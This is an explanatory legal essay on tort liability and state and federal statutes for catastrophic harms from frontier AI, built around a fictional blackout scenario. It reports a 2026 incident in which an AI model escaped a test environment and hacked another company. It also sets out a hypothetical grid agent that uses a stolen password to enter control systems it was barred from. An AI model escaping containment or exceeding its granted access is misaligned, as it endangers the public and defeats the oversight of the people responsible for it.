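# Liability for critical harms from frontier AI models, and whether military and intelligence uses should be exempt

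## Who can be made to pay when an AI model causes a catastrophe

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and statutes usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. A critical harm is one above a legal threshold, typically 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Liability law determines who must compensate the victims when a frontier model causes such a harm. In the United States, most of this law is tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which injured people can sue whoever injured them. Since 2025, several states have added statutes on frontier models, and Congress is considering more. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use these models, and the law has long treated harm by the state differently from harm by a company.

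### From the developer to the user

The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the handful of companies that dominate this work. The deployer puts the model to use. A deployer that first builds the model into a product for others, by adding its own data, instructions and software tools, is also called an integrator. The user types a request or gives a task to an agent, which is a model that carries out multi-step plans on a computer, whereas a chatbot only answers. For example, a hospital might buy a triage assistant from an integrator, which pays the developer for access to the model. The hospital is then a deployer, and the nurse at the screen is the user. One company can also fill all these roles,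 as when a developer uses its newest model in its own research.

Each party controls a different part of the risk. The developer can test the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and guard it against theft. The deployer decides which systems an agent may access and whether a person must approve its actions. The user may be careless or may be a criminal who intended the harm, and a criminal rarely has enough money to pay for a catastrophe. People seeking compensation therefore tend to turn to the deployer or the developer.

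The word "deploy" can mislead drafters. In the California and New York statutes, it means making a model available to a third party, which the developer normally does itself. A grid company that buys access to a model and runs it is a deployer in the ordinary sense and in most writing on liability, but it does not "deploy" the model under either statute.

The deployer can also be the state. An army may use a model to plan its supply lines, and an intelligence agency may use one to look for weaknesses in foreign software. The developer may contribute about as much to the risk as it does when the deployer is private, but the victim's chance of getting the deployer into court is different.

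### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent even if it follows the usual practice in its industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1932 case in which a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care. Most tugs had no radio at the time, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo at stake.

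Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. If a soda bottle explodes in a waitress's hand, she can recover damages from the bottler without showing which of its workers made the mistake. Ramakrishnan traces part of this doctrine to the difficulty an injured customer would have in proving what happened inside the factory.

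Strict liability goes further and does not require fault. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall no matter how carefully it laid the charges.

Under any of these rules, the victim must also prove causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills has not caused a customer's death if the customer never swallowed them. Harm from an AI model may involve several companies and perhaps a criminal, and each defendant has a reason to argue that someone later in the sequence broke the chain of causation.

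Sovereign immunity bars suits against a government that has not consented to them. For example, a driver hit by an army truck can sue the United States only because Congress passed a statute allowing such suits.

The choice of liability rule matters a great deal when even the developer poorly understands the model that caused the harm. In a negligence suit, victims have to show what the developer should have done but didn't. In a product liability suit, they have to show that the model was defective. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the model caused the harm.

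### American law in late 2026

No American statute sets a general rule of liability for critical harms from AI, so ordinary tort law applies. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly reaches AI developers today. Product liability might also reach them, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and if it is a service, victims can sue only for negligence. The first court to rule on whether AI models are products was more willing to call them products than Ramakrishnan is. Even if other courts follow, product liability depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover harm from a model that the developer is still using in-house, a stolen copy of a model, or many of the models that developers let anyone download for free.

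Negligence law could also leave large losses uncompensated in a disaster like a blackout, because it imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. A factory that stands idle for a month because the power is out may recover nothing if no machine was broken and nobody was hurt.

The case law so far concerns much smaller harms. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a federal court in Florida declined in 2025 to dismiss the case. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so no jury decided whether anyone had been negligent. Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, alleging in one complaint that its chatbot encouraged a minor to kill himself and in another that it fed a man's delusions about his mother until he killed her. Each case concerns one death or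 a few. These suits test whether a developer owes a duty to its users, not what happens when thousands of strangers sue, several companies blame one another and the damages exceed any one company's assets.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which Ramakrishnan cites, bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously, but the victim must still prove the rest of the case.

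California, New York and Illinois have also passed statutes specifically on frontier models. They require large developers to publish a safety framework (a document describing how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks), to follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois also requires an independent audit. None of the three statutes gives victims of a catastrophe a right to sue.

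| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Compulsory |
| Highest penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
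| Who sues for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Can an injured person sue under the statute? | No right in the text, but no clause denying one | No, by express clause | No, by express clause |
| Claims under other law, such as negligence | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the New York State Senate's text, creates no private right of action (a right to sue under the statute). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives the act's dates. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has a similar clause in the version that the Senate engrossed before final passage. *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026), in the Legal Examiner, confirms that the signed act creates no such right either, and adds that it covers companies that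 build the models but not businesses that use them.

California's statute is less explicit. The copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, contains no clause against private suits, so an injured person's lawyer might ask a court to infer a right to sue. The court would probably refuse, because the statute lets only the Attorney General recover the penalty. The legislature also provided for individual suits where it wanted them, by letting certain employees sue if their company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic risk.

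The penalties are no substitute for damages, because their size does not depend on the victims' losses and none of the three statutes directs the money to victims. In Illinois, the money goes into a fund of the Attorney General's office.

The statutes may still help a plaintiff indirectly. All three preserve rights and remedies under other law and require developers to write down what they regard as a sound way to manage catastrophic risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary safety standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts measure a defendant's conduct against reasonable practice. If they are right, a plaintiff would have good evidence against a developer that published a framework and then ignored it. No court has yet tested this argument in a case involving a frontier model. New York's act still allows a large developer to argue that another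 person or factor was responsible for the harm.

Another California statute, SB 813, covers the weight of an audit in court. Under the law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and developers may choose whether to use them. The law firm Pillsbury described an early version as a "certification shield" that gave developers whose systems had passed an affirmative defence against certain civil claims. The final text, in GovBuddy's copy of *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a jury can consider a developer's audit and still find the developer negligent.

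Congress may change much of this. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers, modeled on product liability law. Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill on testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The law firm Baker Botts writes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the draft would override some state laws on those subjects and is one of several competing proposals.

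No AI model seems to have caused a catastrophe so far. Baker Botts concluded from AI companies' own recent incident reports that no incident had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Ramakrishnan finds no sign in the public record that anyone has carried out a biological attack with a model's help. The closest thing to a warning came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The state statutes are aimed at this kind of conduct, but on a far larger scale. The evidence that no catastrophe has happened is limited because it comes largely from the companies that would be sued, and Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Still, a harm that killed dozens of people or cost a billion dollars would be hard to hide,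 although a model's role in it might be easier to conceal.

### An invented blackout

With no real case to argue from, an invented one has to do. **Everything in the following example is fictional, including the numbers.**

Developer D trains a frontier model. Grid company U builds an agent on it to help run a regional power network, so U is the deployer and there is no separate integrator. One winter night the agent cuts the region's power. Nobody at D or U ordered or wanted this. The blackout kills 120 people, and the total loss, deaths included, is $60 billion. To keep the comparison of rules simple, the whole sum counts as loss the law could make somebody pay for, although present negligence law might not cover some of the economic loss.

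Before the event, the probability of such a blackout was 1 in 1,000 a year, so the expected loss was $60 billion × 1/1,000, or $60 million a year. Both companies could have reduced this expected loss.

| | Developer D | Grid company U |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $20 million | $7 million |
| Cut in the yearly probability | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss avoided per year | $30 million | $12 million |
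| Most it can pay in damages | $30 billion | $3 billion |

A good rule would lead both D and U to take precautions, because each precaution saves society more than it costs. D would spend $20 million to save $30 million a year in expectation, and U would spend $7 million to save $12 million. If the two reductions in probability add up, taking both precautions lowers the probability to 3 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $18 million. Adding the $27 million spent on precautions brings the yearly cost to society to $45 million, compared with $50 million if only D acts, $55 million if only U acts and $60 million if neither does.

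Paying for the harm afterwards is a separate problem, because D and U together can raise only $33 billion. Even a judgment that bankrupted both of them would leave $27 billion of the loss with the victims, their insurers or the taxpayer.

In a second version, an intelligence agency, A, takes U's place. A runs the agent for its own operations, and again the power goes out without anyone having intended it. The deaths, the loss, the probabilities and the cost of each precaution are the same. But A is part of the state, so it is backed by public funds, while U has $3 billion. The victims can recover from those public funds only as far as the state allows. D may be the only defendant left, and it may argue that it merely supplied what the government asked for.

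How should the $60 billion be divided among D, U and the people who suffered the blackout, and should the split change if the deployer is A?

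## Defining the harm and the model that trigger the rule

Before a court can divide the $60 billion from the blackout under a special rule for AI catastrophes, it has to decide whether the rule applies. That depends on how the statute defines the harm and the model. Nearly all the texts now in circulation combine a number of casualties with a figure of $1 billion, but whether they cover the blackout depends on the wording around those numbers.

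### Five definitions side by side

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would shield developers from liability for critical harms. It is separate from SB 315, which has been enacted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would instead make developers strictly liable. It is a model bill from July 2026 that the institute, an advocacy group, wrote for state legislatures to adopt.

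The other three texts concern oversight. California's SB 53 (AGORA's copy) is the only one of the five already in force. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) is a bipartisan federal bill. The AEGIS Act is Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the draft's thresholds.

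| | SB 3444 | ARCH Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead, or 500 or more with substantial injury or illness | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in property | More than $1 billion in property damage | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | More than $1 billion in damage |
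| Alternative trigger | None | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | None | None | None |
| Timing | No period stated | Deaths and injuries: one event or 12 months. Property: 12 months | Single incident | Single incident | Risk must be foreseeable and imminent |
| Cause | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or autonomous conduct that would be a crime in a human | Any | Help with such a weapon; autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading the developer's or user's control | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from the developer's control |
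| Link to the model | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute" | "Materially contribute", in Anthropic's June framework |
| Test for the model | Over 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute cost | Capability, plus a compute test for the developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations plus a test of the developer's revenue or spending, in the June framework |
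| Consequence | Protection from liability | Strict liability | Safety plans and incident reports | Federal oversight and audits | Court order blocking the model |

The three texts with a threshold of 50 people are closely related. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company took its threshold directly from California law, and the FRONTIER Act follows SB 53 almost phrase by phrase.

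California's casualty threshold came out of bargaining over the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) confirms the final definition and lists more than ten ways amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. But an earlier version, which the committee also analysed, required more than 100 casualties, so lowering the number to 50 widened the bill on this point. Neither analysis derives either number from any fact about AI.

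Drafters should also read the thresholds literally, since "more than 50" starts at 51 and "100 or more" starts at 100. Every definition counts serious injuries towards the total except the ARCH Act's, which counts deaths and injuries separately. The committee's synopsis of SB 53 gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which is stricter than the statute because it leaves out serious injuries.

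### What the wording changes

Suppose a model gives bad medical advice that kills two people a week. After a year 104 people are dead, but no single incident has killed more than two, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't apply. The ARCH Act counts the deaths together, even across different models, as long as the same developer made or controls those models. SB 3444 doesn't specify a period for counting deaths, so a judge would have to decide whether to add them together.

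Adding up harm over a year covers a model that does damage widely and slowly. But by the time a hundredth death triggers the rule, the families of the first 99 may already have sued for negligence, and some may have lost or settled. Some of them could presumably sue again, because the ARCH Act preserves claims under other law and allows six years to sue, but it is unclear whether those who settled could. The clause on property damage also has a gap, because it omits the words that tie the yearly total of deaths or injuries to a single developer.

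The list of causes matters more than the casualty figure. A closed list confines the rule to dangers that legislators associate with advanced AI, such as engineered pathogens and models that escape control. It gives developers some idea of what to test for and leaves everything else to ordinary law. Some short lists are much broader than they look. SB 3444 has only two items, but the second covers any autonomous conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or negligence if a human did it. SB 53 names cyberattacks and four crimes, and its list does not include accidental killing.

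Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that AI-powered fraud falls outside Anthropic's list. That criticism of the AEGIS draft is fair, but it doesn't apply to California's law, which includes theft by false pretense if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Neither the draft nor the law would cover fraud by a person who uses a model as a tool.

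The causal wording matters most when a criminal uses the model to harm people. If a terrorist releases a pathogen that he made with a model's help, the developer will argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. The word "caused" in the ARCH Act allows that argument, while "materially enabled" in SB 3444 largely rules it out. "Materially contribute" in SB 53 also covers the model's help, but the bill separately excludes information that was publicly accessible in much the same form from another source. The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion.

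### Compute or capability

A compute test is attractive because a developer can count the arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the criteria for that review show that legislators wanted a simple test that lets developers tell early whether the law covers them and lets outsiders check the answer. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

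Compute is only a proxy for danger, however, and it becomes a worse one as training grows more efficient. Anthropic (2026) concedes this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, the June document on which its draft bill builds. The framework sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and adds that a test based on capability may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could only raise the compute threshold. If Anthropic is right about the trend, the official would need the power to lower it. Raising the threshold would relieve developers whose models turn out to be harmless, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model below it.

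The ARCH Act applies one test to the company and another to the model. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has conducted a training run above 10^26 operations and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A model counts as a frontier model if it can work across at least two domains, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. A company that has passed the compute threshold would therefore be liable for harm from a small but dangerous model, which a pure compute test might miss. The act would not cover a company that has never trained a model above the threshold, however dangerous its model.

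A capability test is easier to defend in a liability rule than in a reporting duty, because the court applies it after the event. If a model has just caused 120 deaths, its developer can hardly deny that it was capable of doing so. Before the event, a developer or its insurer may have to guess whether the act covers a particular model. The ARCH Act adds to the uncertainty with an exception for a model built and used for one narrow task. Such a model "is not a high-capability AI model", but the act never defines that term, and its main liability clause uses "frontier AI model" instead. In the blackout, D might argue that its model fell under this exception once U had set it to run one power network. The argument looks weak, since D designed the model for general use, but a careful drafter would rule it out.

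### The blackout under each definition

Assume that D's model passes every test for a frontier model. The blackout example so far leaves open what the agent did, so consider two versions.

In the malfunction, the agent misreads a faulty sensor and opens circuit breakers that U had authorised it to control. The ARCH Act covers the blackout because 120 deaths are enough, whatever the cause. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not cover it, because a mistaken reading is not a cyberattack, murder or theft, and the agent did not evade anyone's control. The AEGIS draft excludes it for similar reasons. SB 3444 is harder to apply. Because the agent acted without meaningful human intervention, coverage depends on whether a human operator who did the same thing would have committed a crime. An honest mistake would not be a crime, but grossly careless conduct that kills 120 people might be.

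In the unauthorised act, U tells the agent to cut costs, and the agent uses a password from an engineer's files to enter control systems that U had closed to it and shut them down. A human who did this would probably have committed a computer crime, which is enough for SB 3444. The agent also evaded its user's control, which is enough for SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The AEGIS draft, as Baker Botts and Stanciuc describe it, mentions only escape from the developer's control. If D's own controls still worked, coverage under that draft would depend on whether the intrusion was a cyberattack.

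SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft define a risk, so the question for comparison is whether the blackout is the kind of harm they cover. The AEGIS draft would have an effect only if a further blackout were also imminent.

Now suppose the number of deaths were 99, and then 49. To isolate the effect of that change, both cases have no seriously injured survivors and less than $1 billion in property damage, with lost output making up nearly all of the $60 billion. The assumption about property damage matters because if even 2% of the total were property damage, that would be $1.2 billion, and the number of deaths would no longer affect the result.

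| Does the blackout meet the definition? | 120 deaths | 99 deaths | 49 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, malfunction | Arguable | No | No |
| SB 3444, unauthorised act | Yes | No | No |
| ARCH Act, either version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, malfunction | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, unauthorised act | Yes | Yes | No |
| AEGIS draft, malfunction | No | No | No |
| AEGIS draft, unauthorised act | Probably | Probably | No |

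Under the ARCH Act, the harm would still qualify at 99 deaths, because a regional power network almost certainly counts as critical infrastructure and disrupting it is enough to trigger the rule. Without that clause, 99 deaths would not qualify unless D's models had killed someone else within the same twelve months.

The liability cutoff is less abrupt in practice than on paper, at least in its effect on deterrence. D decides whether to pay for its precaution before any harm occurs, when it cannot know whether a blackout would kill 49 people or 500, so it will respond to the average of the possible outcomes. After the event, disputes over whether the death toll reached the cutoff can dominate the litigation. In a winter blackout, some victims freeze and others die days later of illnesses they already had. If 97 deaths are clearly due to the blackout and eight are doubtful, the lawyers may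 spend years arguing about the eight.

### A threshold can protect the developer or expose it

Which side would want the higher number depends on the statute. Under the ARCH Act, the victims want the event to qualify because they can then recover from D without proving fault. Under SB 3444, D wants it to qualify because D then owes nothing if it published the required safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

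SB 3444 produces strange results. In the unauthorised version with 120 deaths, D could have $30 billion available and pay none of it. With 99 deaths, the shield disappears and the victims can sue D for negligence, so the lower death toll leaves them legally better off. In the malfunction version, D would have to argue that its agent's behaviour would be criminal in a human, while the victims' lawyers would argue that the agent had made an innocent mistake.

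Each choice in the definition has opposite effects on developers' liability under the ARCH Act and SB 3444. Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 would extend strict liability to more disasters under the ARCH Act, but would extend immunity to more disasters under SB 3444. The phrase "materially enabled" covers harms that a criminal committed with a model's help, so in SB 3444 it adds to the harms for which developers don't have to pay.

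A drafter who copies a definition from another statute needs to check what the definition does there. California wrote its threshold for safety plans and incident reports, and Anthropic reused it in a power to take a model off the market. When critics said the threshold was too high, Cimino replied that it "does not absolve companies of liability". That is correct for the AEGIS draft, where failing to meet the threshold only makes this blocking power unavailable, but it would be wrong for a liability shield with the same wording.

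### Whether to have a threshold at all

The argument for limiting a special liability rule to catastrophic harm is that ordinary law handles smaller harms reasonably well, where the defendants are few and can afford to pay. The ARCH Act's findings describe catastrophic harm as too large for any victim, deployer or downstream provider to absorb or insure against. A rule limited to such losses leaves the rest of tort law unchanged.

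This argument supports having a threshold more than it supports setting it at $1 billion. Either D or U could cover a $1 billion loss in full, but they can't cover $60 billion. The ARCH Act also relies on the claim that reasonable care cannot remove the risk of developing frontier models, but if that is true, it is also true of the risk of an accident that kills ten people. Legislators may still prefer to start with the largest disasters, which is a defensible political judgment. The $1 billion figure has little basis other than the figure in the previous bill.

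The case against thresholds has grown stronger since the summer. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. He argues that the high thresholds would therefore trigger nothing, although any reasonable person would want such an event reported. This is a persuasive objection to the power to block a model, but a weaker one on reporting, because Cimino says the AEGIS draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Cimino also accepted that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

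Other texts use lower triggers for lesser duties. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury, and under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. A legislature can likewise require reports of near misses while reserving a special liability rule for disasters.

For liability itself, the ARCH Act's infrastructure clause is the main alternative to counting deaths. It covers the blackout whether 120 people die or none do, so nobody has to prove what caused the hundredth death. But the act does not say how long an outage must last, or how many people it must affect, before the disruption is "significant", so D could face strict liability for a power cut of a few hours in which nobody was hurt. A minimum duration or number of households would fix that, but it would also bring back a sharp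 cutoff, though a less severe one.

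## Choosing how strict the rule should be

Once a disaster meets the definition, the standard of liability determines what the victims must prove to win their case. The standards under discussion range from a conditional shield, the easiest on developers, through negligence and product liability to strict liability. To see the effect of the standard alone, suppose for now that D could pay the whole $60 billion from the blackout and that the victims sue only D.

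### Immunity in return for a published plan

SB 3444 would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer must also have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments at the time of release. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk, so a developer that carelessly overlooked the risk would keep its immunity. To overcome that immunity, victims would have to prove what the developer's staff knew or find a breach of the publication rules.

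The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, which results it would treat as dangerous, how it reduces the risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the bill's text on the Illinois General Assembly's website sets no minimum standard for any of this. A developer could describe weak tests, carry them out as described and still qualify. Read literally, the condition also covers only what the developer did before release. If a developer promised to monitor its model in use and then stopped, it would still meet the condition.

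This gives D a reason to promise little. If D left its $20 million precaution out of the protocol, it could skip the precaution and owe the victims nothing, whereas it could lose its immunity for skipping a precaution it had written in.

A developer that already has a similar protocol can also qualify in either of two ways. It can agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models. Or it can sign an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing and lets the government publish information about evaluations of released models. The bill doesn't require the developer to do well in those evaluations.

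The shortcuts also contain a drafting error. Under the bill, a developer who takes one "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the condition on intent and recklessness as well as the publication rules. A court probably would not read that phrase as protecting a reckless developer, but anyone who reuses the text should limit the phrase to the publication rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI said it was working with states towards a consistent safety framework that could inform a national one. It did not mention the immunity in its statement, but cited penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York, although SB 3444 as introduced has none. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability"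 and testified for a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require independent audits. Anthropic's description is close to accurate for an accident like the blackout, but it overstates the immunity, since developers would still be liable if they acted intentionally or recklessly, or if their model caused a smaller harm.

The bill has stalled. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026, and the Senate extended its committee deadline three times. On 22 May the Senate, which had not voted on the bill, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where Illinois bills go when they miss a deadline.

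Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more demanding bargain. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly to the technology, so he wants several private bodies to compete with different technical standards. They would examine the whole company rather than each model, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

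Unlike SB 3444, Ball's proposal would require someone other than the developer to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Its protection is also narrower, because it covers only harms caused by misuse. It would apply if a terrorist used D's model to make a pathogen, but if the agent cut the power because of its own malfunction, D would remain liable under ordinary law. The proposal's weakness is that certifiers need clients and may compete for them by being lenient. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards, but what the public gets in exchange for protecting developers depends on how well those safeguards work. If a certifier misses a serious lapse, victims of misuse may lose their claims and get very little in return.

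### Negligence and the problem of proof

In a negligence suit, D's victims must show that D owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their losses. D can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable precautions. OpenAI used this defence in its answer to the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, saying that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly before release and installed safeguards.

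Causation is hard to prove because the victims have to link the blackout to D's carelessness, not just to D's model. The precaution D skipped would have halved the probability of a blackout. If the victims know only that, there is a 50% chance that the precaution would have prevented this blackout. Civil courts normally require more than 50%, so the victims would narrowly lose.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI, but that negligence is the wrong standard. One reason is that negligence requires a plaintiff to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. A plaintiff may prove that a developer should have tested more but be unable to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner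 workings.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. D's victims would get to a jury under that approach. He is probably right about the general tendency, but whether a court applied it to D's victims would depend on the judge.

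Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make the breach easier to prove. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

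Of the two versions of the blackout, only the unauthorised act, in which the agent used an engineer's password, fits the first definition. For the malfunction, in which the agent misread a faulty sensor, the victims would have to argue that people clearly expect a grid agent not to black out a region over one bad reading. That expectation seems reasonable, but D would point out that human operators sometimes make the same mistake without being negligent.

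### Product liability

How much product liability helps victims depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect, as in the exploding soda bottle, is a flaw in a particular unit. A model's dangerous tendency is usually present in every copy, so it is more likely to count as a design defect.

Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, they ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. Under the risk-benefit test, they weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Ramakrishnan considers both the risk-benefit test and the law on inadequate warnings close to negligence. A developer could win under the risk-benefit test by showing that its design was reasonable. The consumer-expectations test is stricter, but courts mostly apply it to malfunctions so plain that a jury could infer negligence anyway.

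Ramakrishnan names Catherine Sharkey as the most prominent academic defender of product liability for AI, and the AI LEAD Act also builds on it. Product liability appeals to reformers because courts already know it and it can ease victims' burden of proof. Ramakrishnan is open to a version limited to egregious malfunctions.

In the blackout case, D could argue that its model is a service rather than a product. Courts have disagreed about other software. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, while a California trial court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not. D could also argue that its model was only a component of U's agent, and courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component liable for a defective finished product. Most of the victims, unlike U, never bought anything from D, so a test based on consumers' expectations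 may also give too little weight to people who froze in their homes.

### Strict liability

Under the ARCH Act, the victims would have to prove that they suffered a catastrophic harm and that D's frontier model caused it. D could not defend itself by showing that it took every reasonable precaution, or that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. D could still dispute causation or argue that the harm did not meet the act's definition of catastrophic harm. U would owe nothing under the act, which exempts deployers, though the victims could still sue both companies under other laws.

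The act declares the development, training and release of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", a legal category that includes blasting. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* also compares it to blasting, and to a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The Future of Life Institute justifies the classification on the grounds that the activity carries a high risk of grave harm, reasonable care cannot remove that risk, and only a small number of companies profit from it.

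Courts might not accept the comparison without a statute. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and if it is not in common usage. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power, but he expects a dispute over the first. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread, which would undermine the claim that they are uncommon. He also notes that courts generally apply the category to people who use dangerous things, not to sellers such as gun dealers. A legislature can settle these legal disputes by passing the ARCH Act, but it first has to decide whether strict liability is a good idea.

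The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove fault when a few laboratories control the evidence, that "we can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care", and that the danger remains even with safeguards in place. Only the last point requires strict liability, because negligence law would not compensate victims of disasters that happen despite reasonable care. A negligence rule with an easier burden of proof might solve the first two problems.

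### What D would do under each standard

D's precaution costs $20 million a year and reduces the expected loss from $60 million to $30 million. The table assumes that U takes no precaution, that D is never liable under a negligence rule if it takes its precaution, and that a negligent D must pay for the whole blackout.

| Standard | D's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | D's cheaper choice | Expected yearly loss that victims then bear |
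|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, conditions met | $0 | $20 million | Skip it | $60 million |
| Negligence, breach always proved | $60 million | $20 million | Take it | $30 million |
| Negligence, breach proved in one case out of four | $15 million | $20 million | Skip it | $45 million |
| Strict liability | $60 million | $50 million | Take it | $0 |

Under strict liability, D expects to pay $50 million if it takes the precaution ($20 million for the precaution and $30 million in damages) and $60 million if it doesn't. Negligence gives D an even stronger reason to take the precaution if victims can always prove a breach, because a careful D pays no damages. But if victims can prove a breach in only one case out of four, D saves money by skipping the precaution, because it then expects to pay only $15 million in damages.

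Under negligence, D will take the precaution only if victims can prove a breach in more than one case in three. A malfunction doctrine that raised their success rate from 25% to 40% would therefore have the same effect on D's precaution as strict liability. If courts also made D pay only for blackouts that the precaution would have prevented, D's expected liability would be $30 million if victims could always prove a breach. Victims would then have to prove a breach in more than two cases in three for D to take the precaution. Nobody knows how often they would succeed in cases about frontier models, because no such case has reached a verdict.

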